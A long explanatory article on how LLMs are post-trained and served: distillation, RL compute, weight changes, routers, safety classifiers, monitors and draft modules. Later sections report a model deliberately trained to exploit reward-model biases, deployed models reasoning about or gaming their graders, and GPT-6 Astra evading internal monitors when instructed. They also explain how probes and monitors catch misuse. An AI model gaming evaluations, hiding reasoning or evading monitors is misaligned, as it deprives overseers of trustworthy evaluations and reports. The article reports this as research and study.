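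Gao, Chi and their co-workers made three changes. They gave each domain a set share of the training signal regardless of length, moved more of that signal to domains where the student was still far behind its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every update instead of reusing old ones. With all three changes, one model kept 83.4% of the specialists' gain.

Xiaomi's loss divides by the number of tokens in each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This should prevent the length problem and may be one reason for Xiaomi's better results. The models also differ a hundredfold in total size, so the loss is probably not the only reason.

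Researchers disagree about whether the teachers also conflict with one another. Gao and colleagues measured how far the teachers' token predictions differed and concluded that disagreement was probably not the main problem. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) instead treats conflicting updates to the shared weights as the central challenge. Its method also uses teachers from other domains to assess the student's answer, then gives less weight to tokens on which the teachers disagree and removes the parts of an update that would harm another domain.

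In mathematics, medicine and code, this method gave the best average of the distilled models in each domain. Both findings could be right, because teachers that mostly predict the same tokens can still move the weights in different directions, and the two studies used different domains. The extra teachers make training more expensive.

### Skills the student fails to learn

A student can match its teachers on the tasks it trained on and still get worse at related ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well. The distilled students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics tests similar to the training tasks, but scored 2% to 16% below the original Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems.

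Part of this result follows from how the researchers grouped the tests. They counted a test as similar to the training tasks only if every teacher trained with reinforcement learning kept at least about 97% of the starting model's score on it. The harder group therefore contains the tests on which at least one teacher got worse, and a student that imitates such a teacher will probably get worse too.

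A second experiment avoids most of this problem because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was a larger model that generally did better than the student on the harder tests too. The student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the similar tests but ended 3.7% below its own starting point on the harder ones. This loss disappeared when Wang, Zhou and their co-workers used both a strong teacher and broader training data.

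Another experiment tested whether a student can combine skills learned from different teachers. The student learned coding from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another. It improved on tests of each skill, but on coding tasks with very long inputs it did only about as well as before distillation, and worse than both teachers.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, and it was worse in these experiments. On the harder mathematics tests, students with several teachers lost 11.2 points on average, while models trained with reinforcement learning on the same mixtures lost 15.7. A developer who checks a distilled model only on the tests that its teachers trained for could still miss the loss.

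The studies of failure and imbalance all used models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights, far smaller than those that Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia train this way. These studies show problems that can occur and ways to reduce them, but not how common the problems are in the largest models.

### Why developers split the work

Distillation adds a stage, and every teacher needs its own training run. Developers accept this partly because improving one skill can make another worse, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes as a seesaw effect. Lambert and Timbers similarly write that mixing mathematics, code and agentic tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually leads to trade-offs between them.

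The results from *Open-MOPD* support this. A single model trained on all three domains at once achieved only about half the gain of three separate specialists. But training in one domain can also improve performance in others. Xiaomi reports that training on coding tasks improved the model's mathematics, general reasoning and other tool use.

The other reason for training specialists is that different teams can work on them at the same time and choose their own data, rewards and settings. This is useful because reinforcement learning for mathematics needs little more than questions and known answers, while training a coding agent requires thousands of isolated computers to run programs. If one run fails, the others can continue. Lambert and Timbers consider this separation a big advantage as post-training becomes more complex.

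The developer can also replace one teacher or add another without redesigning the process. After distillation, the developer can train better teachers starting from the student, then distill them into the next student. Nvidia did this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, using updated teachers in the second round of distillation.

Handling many teachers is a technical problem. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, so ten teachers of the same size would have 16 trillion between them. DeepSeek therefore developed a system for scheduling the teachers during distillation.

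The method is spreading but is not yet standard. MAI-Thinking-1 and Kimi K2.5 both came out in 2026 without it, according to the survey. Lambert also says that OpenAI's latest GPT models use it, but cites no source.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

All three patterns now rely on much more reinforcement learning than earlier recipes did. These are the GPU-hours behind Lambert's ratios for R1 and Beam, along with those for a newer model:

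| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 (estimate) |

The figures for R1 come from DeepSeek's papers. For Beam, Lambert multiplied the GPU counts that Reflection AI reported by the length of each run. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks of pretraining and 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain, because its developer, Thinking Machines, did not say how many GPUs it used for pretraining.

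Beam has 501.3 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam's reinforcement learning run produced more than 100 million rollouts. That is about 400 times as many as InstructGPT's 256,000. The run's GPU time works out to roughly four minutes per rollout.

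Rollouts take this long because the model is now trained on whole tasks. It may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again many times before it receives a reward. Reflection started about 1.3 billion isolated computing environments for Beam, including those for experiments and tests, and at the peak used 883,006 virtual processors in addition to the GPUs.

As part of Beam's training, Reflection penalized unnecessary tokens to make the model brief. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way "naively" learns not to solve the task, because giving up takes fewer tokens. He said a model needs a great deal of reinforcement learning before it learns to be both brief and successful.

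The largest companies publish no comparable figures, but the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose chart Lambert reproduces, estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These percentages cover everything the two companies run, including experiments and models they never release, so they do not give the ratio for any single model.

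## Is the final model one network?

The finished model is normally one network with the same architecture as the base model, though a product may run classifiers or other models alongside it. Post-training changes the network's weights, and the developer does not deploy the reward model or other training components.

### What a developer releases

DeepSeek published the V4 weights from before and after post-training, so outsiders can compare them. DeepSeek's model card lists four downloads:

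| Download | Stage | Total weights | Weights used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-Base | After pretraining | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4-Flash | After post-training | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4-Pro-Base | After pretraining | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| V4-Pro | After post-training | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

Post-training did not change the number of parameters in either model. The post-trained versions store some weights at lower precision, which saves memory but adds no parts. None of the downloads is a reward model, a value model, a separate reference model or one of the specialist teachers.

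V4 is a weak test because DeepSeek trained it without a scalar reward model or a value model. Older models provide better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared ten public models with their own earlier versions, weight by weight. One of the ten was trained with PPO, which uses both a reward model and a value model. This comparison works only if each weight in the finished model has a counterpart in the earlier version.

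### Experts, averages and adapters

The word "expert" has two unrelated meanings in *DeepSeek-V4*. It can mean a specialist teacher, which is a complete model, or a block inside a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them:

$$y=E_{\text{shared}}(h)+\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,E_i(h)$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and *y* is the output. *E* with the subscript "shared" is a block that processes every token, *S* is the small set of other blocks chosen for this token, and *g* is the weight given to each of them.

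The model selects blocks again at every layer, and no block could answer a question by itself. The selection need not depend on subject matter. In V4's first several layers, a fixed rule picks the blocks from the token's ID number alone, so the word "the" goes to the same blocks in a poem as in a proof.

Some developers also average several checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

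Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces one set of weights, which takes no more computation to run than any of the originals. An ensemble runs every network and combines their outputs. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. One checkpoint has weights 1 and 3, and another has 3 and 1, so both triple the input. An ensemble of the two also triples it, but the averaged network has weights 2 and 2 and multiplies the input by 4. Averaging therefore works best when the checkpoints have similar weights, for instance because they come from the same training run. Some developers merge the weights of specialist models, which has the same limitation.

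A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million weights. With a rank of 256, *B* has 256 columns and *A* has 256 rows, so together they hold about 4.2 million weights, or 6% as many. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used this rank to train Llama 3.3 70B in several stages. They froze each finished adapter and trained a new one on top of it, then added all the adapters together at the end.

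A developer can store an adapter in its own file or merge it into the model's weights. The model's outputs are the same either way, apart from rounding, because *Wh* + *B*(*Ah*) equals (*W* + *BA*)*h*. A separate file makes it easy to switch between several adapters on one base model, but an adapter cannot generate text without the model it was trained for.

### Is RLHF a thin layer over the base model?

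RLHF is sometimes pictured as a thin layer over a base model that is still intact underneath. Measurements of the weights support part of this picture. Mukherjee and colleagues counted the weights that stayed the same during reinforcement learning or preference training:

| Model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
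| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |

SFT, by contrast, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

"Unchanged" here means that any change was too small to count. The models use a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. If training moves it by much less than one step, the stored weight stays the same. The researchers also ignored differences of up to 0.00001.

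So few weights change mainly, it seems, because of the text the model trains on. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own best answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though this was ordinary SFT. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference, lowering the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%.

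On-policy distillation changes fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning, but more than reinforcement learning. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B on mathematics, which left 8.1% of its weights unchanged. Starting from the fine-tuned model, distillation from a larger teacher left 51.6% unchanged, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left 77.2%. Both methods train the model on its own text, but distillation produces larger updates because the teacher provides a signal for every token.

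Shen and colleagues also measured how far training rotated the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. In a representative layer, SFT rotated some of them by more than 10 degrees, distillation by about 1 degree and GRPO by less than 0.5 degrees. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved more of the model's main structure. The comparison is not perfectly even, since SFT started from the base model and the other two methods started from the model SFT had produced.

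Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from RL are spread about evenly through nearly all the weight matrices, so they do not form a separate layer. In the usual pipeline, SFT comes before RL, so the base model does not stay intact either. If SFT leaves 8.1% of the weights unchanged, later training will normally reduce that share further.

The two studies seem to disagree about how many directions the updates use. Mukherjee and colleagues report that updates from reinforcement learning have nearly full rank, which means that they reach almost every direction available to a matrix. Shen and colleagues describe the updates from distillation as low-dimensional, using a measure called stable rank:

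$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The σ values give the size of the change in each direction, largest first. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is 4, but the stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03, because almost all the change is in one direction. An update can therefore have full rank and still be concentrated in a few directions.

This concentration appears early in distillation. When Shen and colleagues restricted the rest of training to 16 directions found near the start, distillation worked as well as it did without the restriction, while SFT did worse.

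### Why a sparse change is not a separate part

The effect of changing a weight depends on the weights around it. The tiny network from earlier, with weights 2 and 3, multiplies its input by 6. Raising the first weight to 2.5 increases this multiplier by 1.5, to 7.5. Raising the second to 4 instead increases it by 2, to 8. Making both changes increases it by 4, to 10, rather than by 3.5, the sum of the separate increases. A network made only of the changes, 0.5 and 1, would halve its input, and we can learn little from that about their effect in the original network.

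In a language model trained with RLHF, every token passes through both changed and unchanged weights in each layer, so there is no point where the base model finishes and an RLHF part takes over. A developer who has the models from before and after RLHF can subtract one from the other and store the difference as a compact file. Removing that difference restores the earlier model, but this would work just as well if every weight had changed, so it doesn't show that RLHF added a separate part.

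Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training while updating only the sparse set of weights that had changed in the original run. With DPO, 94.0% of the model's weights ended up the same as in the original run, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 40.3% to 41.9%. Updating only the sparse set was therefore enough for learning, but the model still used the frozen weights in every calculation.

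### Does post-training mostly change style?

The thin-layer idea also has a version about behavior, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In this view, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. GPT-4's exam results fit the hypothesis, since RLHF barely changed them.

DeepSeek's model card allows a rough check on newer models, because two tests appear in the results both before and after post-training. V4 can answer directly or reason in writing first, with the same weights:

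| Test | Model | Base model | Post-trained, no reasoning | Post-trained, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | V4-Pro | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | V4-Flash | 30.1 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | V4-Flash | 68.3 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Post-training hardly improved factual recall, and scores were lower when the model answered directly. The larger model's lead on SimpleQA-Verified was 25.1 points before post-training and 23.8 afterwards with maximum reasoning, which supports the view that facts come from pretraining. But on MMLU-Pro, both models improved by 9 points or more, and the smaller one nearly matched the larger one. The base models had worked examples in their prompts, so small differences between scores before and after post-training mean little.

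Written reasoning has an even larger effect. On the February 2026 HMMT mathematics competition, V4-Pro scored 31.7% without reasoning and 95.2% with maximum reasoning. The hypothesis describes early RLHF much better than it describes current reasoning models. Its supporters could call long reasoning a format that brings out what the base model could already do, and there is some evidence for this, such as the base model that could solve almost every coding problem in 64 attempts. But a model that reliably solves a problem on the first attempt is far more useful than one that needs 64, and "style" describes that difference poorly.

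### Does the policy aim for reward?

A policy trained with a reward model could pick up habits that earned high scores, such as writing long answers, or it could learn to predict what the reward model would score highly and write that. The two policies would behave alike until they learned something new about the reward model.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning generally will not produce agents that mainly pursue reward. The essay covers methods such as PPO, in which the reward only determines how the weights change. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the calculations about trash and cans that led to the action. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but the robot has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened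 a tendency to seek button presses.

In response to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as clearing up trash. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not mainly try to maximize their number of descendants.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from human comparisons, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing actions because they should lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first approach over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, applied this to human feedback, where a model could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person would rate highest.

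This reply is strongest when the reward is often slightly wrong, as it is with a reward model that favors flattery or lists. Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. The essay says Turner had not yet analyzed the effect of pretraining, and Turner has since accepted this point. What happens in a real assistant depends on the training data and the errors in the reward, so neither argument settles the question.

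### A model trained to please reward models

It is possible to train a language model that aims to please its grader. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, did so at Anthropic, starting from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on artificial documents that presented these biases as real.
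2. They used SFT and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They tested it on the other five, which this second phase had never rewarded.

The model also began to exploit the five biases it had not been trained to exploit, and it responded to new biases described in the prompt. When a news article in the prompt reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model sometimes added a needless code block to an answer about solar panels. It did this more when the article was about reward models than when it described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Without the artificial documents, the model generalized much less.

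Marks and colleagues distinguish this model from an ordinary RLHF model, which repeats behavior that earned high scores but would not change its answers after reading about a grader's new preference.

They also looked for signs of this aim inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. They found two features related to reward-model biases. In 100 ordinary chats, these were active on 96% and 91% of the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Strengthening or weakening such features affected the biased behavior, but sometimes in the opposite direction to that expected, so their exact role is unclear.

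In their replication with Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending a film. It was also active on the artificial documents about reward models. But in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so it is not simply a "reward model" feature.

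Both experiments show that a policy can link its behavior to beliefs about a grader. The researchers supplied those beliefs and then rewarded the model for acting on them, so the experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy.

### Reasoning about graders in deployed models

Some deployed models reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalized metagaming" when it appears in the model's written reasoning, and reports a slight increase during training that varied between datasets. Astra did it more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in some tests and less in others. OpenAI found in an earlier study that such reasoning had increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

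The system card uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on this reasoning in a way that makes an evaluation misleading. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the written reasoning and classifies which cases qualify. OpenAI notes that this classification does not establish what caused the behavior. A model might mention a grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model reasons about being graded at significant rates and does not always put this reasoning into words, so someone reading the model's written reasoning can miss cases.

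### What would count as containing a reward model?

The claim that a policy "contains a reward model" can mean several things. If it means that the released weights include a second network that scores answers, the evidence above is against it. If it means that the same weights can judge an answer when asked, it is true of DeepSeek-V4 and probably of any capable assistant. The implicit reward in DPO is a third case, because calculating it requires two models.

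The most interesting meaning is that the policy predicts its grader's score internally and uses the prediction to choose what to write. Good evidence for this would have three parts:

- Researchers could read the grader's score for new answers from the policy's internal activity, including cases where the grader is wrong. Otherwise they might only have found a general sense of quality.
- Changing that internal prediction would change the policy's answers in the expected direction.
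- The policy would adapt to new information about the grader without further training.

The model that Marks and colleagues built clearly passes the third test, and the evidence on the second is mixed. The researchers did not need the first test to show that the model had learned to please reward models, but that test matters for the stronger claim that a policy has a working copy of its grader. Reports of metagaming do not pass any of the three tests, because a model can write about a grader without being able to predict its scores.

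Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, take up the third kind of test. Instilling contrasting beliefs separates two explanations that usually predict the same behavior. Suppose one copy of an assistant learns that its grader prefers short answers and another learns that its grader prefers long ones, while users of both copies want the same thing. If the copies' answers then differ in length, beliefs about the grader are affecting what they write.

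## What else runs when a user sends a request?

The deployed model normally runs inside a larger system. Before the model responds, software assembles its input and may choose between several models. Other networks may check the request, speed up text generation or monitor the model's tool use. A developer can change most of these parts without changing the model's weights.

Suppose someone pastes a long error log into a chatbot and asks why a website keeps crashing. The path this request takes depends on the product, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have each documented different parts of it.

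### Assembling the input

Software uses a chat template to combine the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the user's new message into one text, which the model receives as input.

The system prompt can noticeably change how safely the model behaves. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement in child safety. It largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that uses the same weights in its own product without those instructions would not get this benefit.

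Software also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. When DeepSeek-V4 uses tools, the system keeps all the model's written reasoning for the whole conversation. In ordinary chat, it deletes the reasoning from earlier turns whenever the user sends a new message. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the previous version deleted this reasoning in both cases, so an agent had to work out its plan again after every user message.

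### Routers

A router chooses which model will answer. It differs from the selection of blocks inside a mixture-of-experts network, because it picks a complete model.

The best-known example of routing between models is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" therefore referred to a system with several sets of weights.

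OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including which answers people preferred and when they switched models themselves. Unlike RLHF, which uses human preferences to change how a model answers, this training changed only which model received a question.

OpenAI planned from the start to combine the models into one. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had removed automatic routing for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, who now got the fast model unless they chose reasoning. The change did not cover the more expensive plans, so some ChatGPT requests may still pass through such a router.

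DeepSeek-V4 uses one set of weights in place of separate fast and slow models. It has three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek produced by training specialists with different length penalties and then distilling them into one model. For the highest level, software adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to be as thorough as possible. The user or a program still has to choose the level.

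### Small chores inside the main model

A chatbot often has to make several small decisions before it answers. For the error log, it might need to decide whether to search the web and what to search for. Developers commonly use a separate small model for these decisions.

DeepSeek moved them into the main model with a method called Quick Instruction. Software adds a special token to the end of the text, and each token stands for one chore. The model's next output is the result. The chores are:

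- deciding whether the request needs a web search
- writing the search queries
- identifying the subject area
- judging how authoritative the sources need to be
- deciding whether to open each link in the request
- writing a title for the conversation after the first answer

Quick Instruction saves computation by reusing the main model's key-value cache. As a Transformer processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token in this cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A separate model can't use these results because its weights are different. If the error log has 20,000 tokens, the small model must process all of them before it can output anything. The main model has already processed them or must do so anyway, so each chore adds only the special token and a short output. The system can also run some chores in parallel.

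DeepSeek reports that this method shortens the wait for the first word of the answer and gives the company one fewer model to maintain. The main model uses more compute per token than a small one, so the method should help most when the request is long and the outputs of the side tasks are short.

### Fable, Mythos and their classifiers

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, show why the model and the system need separate names. They have the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with additional safeguards and lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a small number of trusted partners.

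The additional safeguards are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that detect certain requests or harmful outputs. The new ones cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. If a classifier flags a request, the result depends on where the request came from:

| Source of the request | What happens after a classifier flags it |
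|---|---|
| Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Claude Opus model answers, and the app tells the user |
| Programming interface, default setting | The system blocks the request and returns the category of the reason |
| Programming interface, if the developer opts in | A fallback model answers, and the response records this |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and nobody can switch this off |

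At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, so someone who selected Fable 5 could receive an answer from a different network. Anthropic found in early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and it considers the two configurations to perform effectively the same in those sessions.

The card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, explains how the cybersecurity safeguard works. It has two stages:

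1. A probe reads the main model's internal activity on every request and escalates anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the escalated requests. The system combines its verdict with the probe's to decide whether to block.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in one layer's activity by a weight and adds up the results, much as a reward model's last layer does. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already produced the numbers. If the larger classifier uses a tenth as much computation as answering the request, running it on every request would increase total computation by 10%. If the probe flags 3% of requests and the classifier runs only on those, the classifier adds 0.3%.

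A safeguard probe of this kind is only partly separate from the main model. Anthropic trained the probe for a different purpose, but it cannot work without the main model's internal activity.

### What the safeguards do to performance

Safeguards can greatly change a product's measured ability. In one Anthropic test with all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but its classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity tests. Most interfaces then send the task to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like that older model on such tasks. Anthropic therefore doesn't report separate cybersecurity results for it.

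Classifiers also flag harmless work. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A footnote attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

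$$S=(1-f)\,S_{\text{main}}+f\,S_{\text{fallback}}$$

*S* is the system's score, and *f* is the share of tasks that go to the fallback model. For example, if the main model would solve 80% of the tasks and the fallback model would solve 60%, sending a quarter of the tasks to the fallback gives a system score of 75%. The formula applies when the diverted tasks are as hard as the others and changing models partway through a task causes no disruption.

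Users can easily mistake such a change for a change in the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after the United States imposed export controls, then brought it back on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. Many users thought the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, outside testers found that the weights were the same and that the system was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

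In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Flagged biology requests then went to a newer fallback model, Opus 5. Within about two months, people using "Fable 5" had therefore used several versions of the system, apparently all with the same model weights.

The latest pair keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also identifies the safeguards as the only difference.

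The version of Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers relaxes only some safeguards, although the 5.1 card uses the words "no safeguards" when it explains how Anthropic tested the model. The same weights also power Claude Security, which scans companies' code for flaws, so one trained model can appear in at least three products with different rules.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

OpenAI also distinguishes between the model and the full system in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It runs its tests of difficult requests without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model's own behavior is safe enough. Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, also target the model alone. The company says these results measure one layer of protection, and that classifiers and other safeguards make the full system harder to misuse.

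Some safeguards need information that the model doesn't have. For example, an OpenAI safeguard called safety context combines warning signs from several conversations. A model that reads only the current conversation could miss a pattern that develops over several days.

In other cases, the model and the system work together. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. Other parts of the system limit what teenagers see, suggest breaks and give parents controls. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk. The weights contain the cautious behavior, but a signal from the system has to trigger it, so testing either part alone would not show how well they work together.

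### Tools and live monitoring

Investigating the website's crashes may require searching the web or running a command. The model can only write a request for the action in a fixed format. Separate software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent may repeat this hundreds of times without any change to the model's weights.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs of misalignment. The monitor checks for harmful actions by the model, such as going beyond what the user authorized, whereas a safety classifier like Fable's mainly checks for misuse by the user. OpenAI says the monitoring uses a significant amount of computing power. The system follows an internal one that alerts staff who can stop the work.

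OpenAI presents monitoring as an extra safeguard and relies mainly on the model's alignment. It found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. These tests were deliberately adversarial, so they do not show how often Astra evades monitors in normal use, but they are a good reason not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing went wrong.

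Monitoring can also happen offline, after the work is finished. This can reveal a problem and help the developer prevent the next one, but it cannot stop the original action. Anthropic's main system for checking internal use is offline and uses Opus 4.8 as the monitor. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models at that level, Anthropic also keeps customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It does not train new Claude models on this data.

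### Draft modules

Some systems use a small extra network to speed up the main model, which normally has to run once for each token. In speculative decoding, this network, called a draft module, proposes the next token or tokens, and the main model checks them all in one run. Checking several tokens takes only slightly longer than producing one, because much of the time in each run goes to moving weights from memory.

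Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), give a rule that leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. If the draft module gives a token the probability *q* and the main model gives it *p*, the software accepts the proposed token with probability:

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If the software rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the draft module gave too little probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The main model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, but the draft module gives them 0.8 and 0.2:

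| What happens | How often | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| The draft proposes A and the software accepts it | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | A |
| The draft proposes A and the software rejects it | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | B |
| The draft proposes B and the software accepts it | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | B |

A comes out 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, exactly as if the main model had worked alone. A poor draft module slows the system down without making the answers worse. In practice, rounding can cause small differences, and a developer can choose a looser rule that trades some accuracy for speed.

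The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a module of this kind. DeepSeek trained it together with the main model to predict one token further ahead, mainly because this improved the main model. The main model can run without the module or use it as a drafter. With the module as drafter, the main model accepted 85% to 90% of the proposed tokens, and the system produced about 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Xiaomi reports a speedup of up to 2.6 times for MiMo-V2-Flash with three drafting layers.

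DeepSeek-V4 has the same draft modules as V3, so its operators can use them in the same way. These modules are an exception to the division between training and use, because they can help with both.

### Does a reward model ever run at serving time?

A reward model can run on live requests, usually for best-of-*n* selection, where the user sees only the answer with the highest score.

On average, the best of *n* answers ranks higher than a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of all the answers the model might write, according to the reward model. With 4 answers this is 80%, and with 64 it is 98.5%. The answers that users see can therefore change a lot even though the weights stay the same. If no two answers get the same score, the KL divergence from the model's normal output is:

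$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 64 answers this is about 3.2.

The classic example is WebGPT, a 2021 research system from OpenAI. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

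They also compared this selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model. Both methods started from a model with 175 billion weights that had learned only by imitation. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more web pages and judge afterwards which were useful. Best-of-64 also used far more computation per question, so the comparison does not show that it was more efficient.

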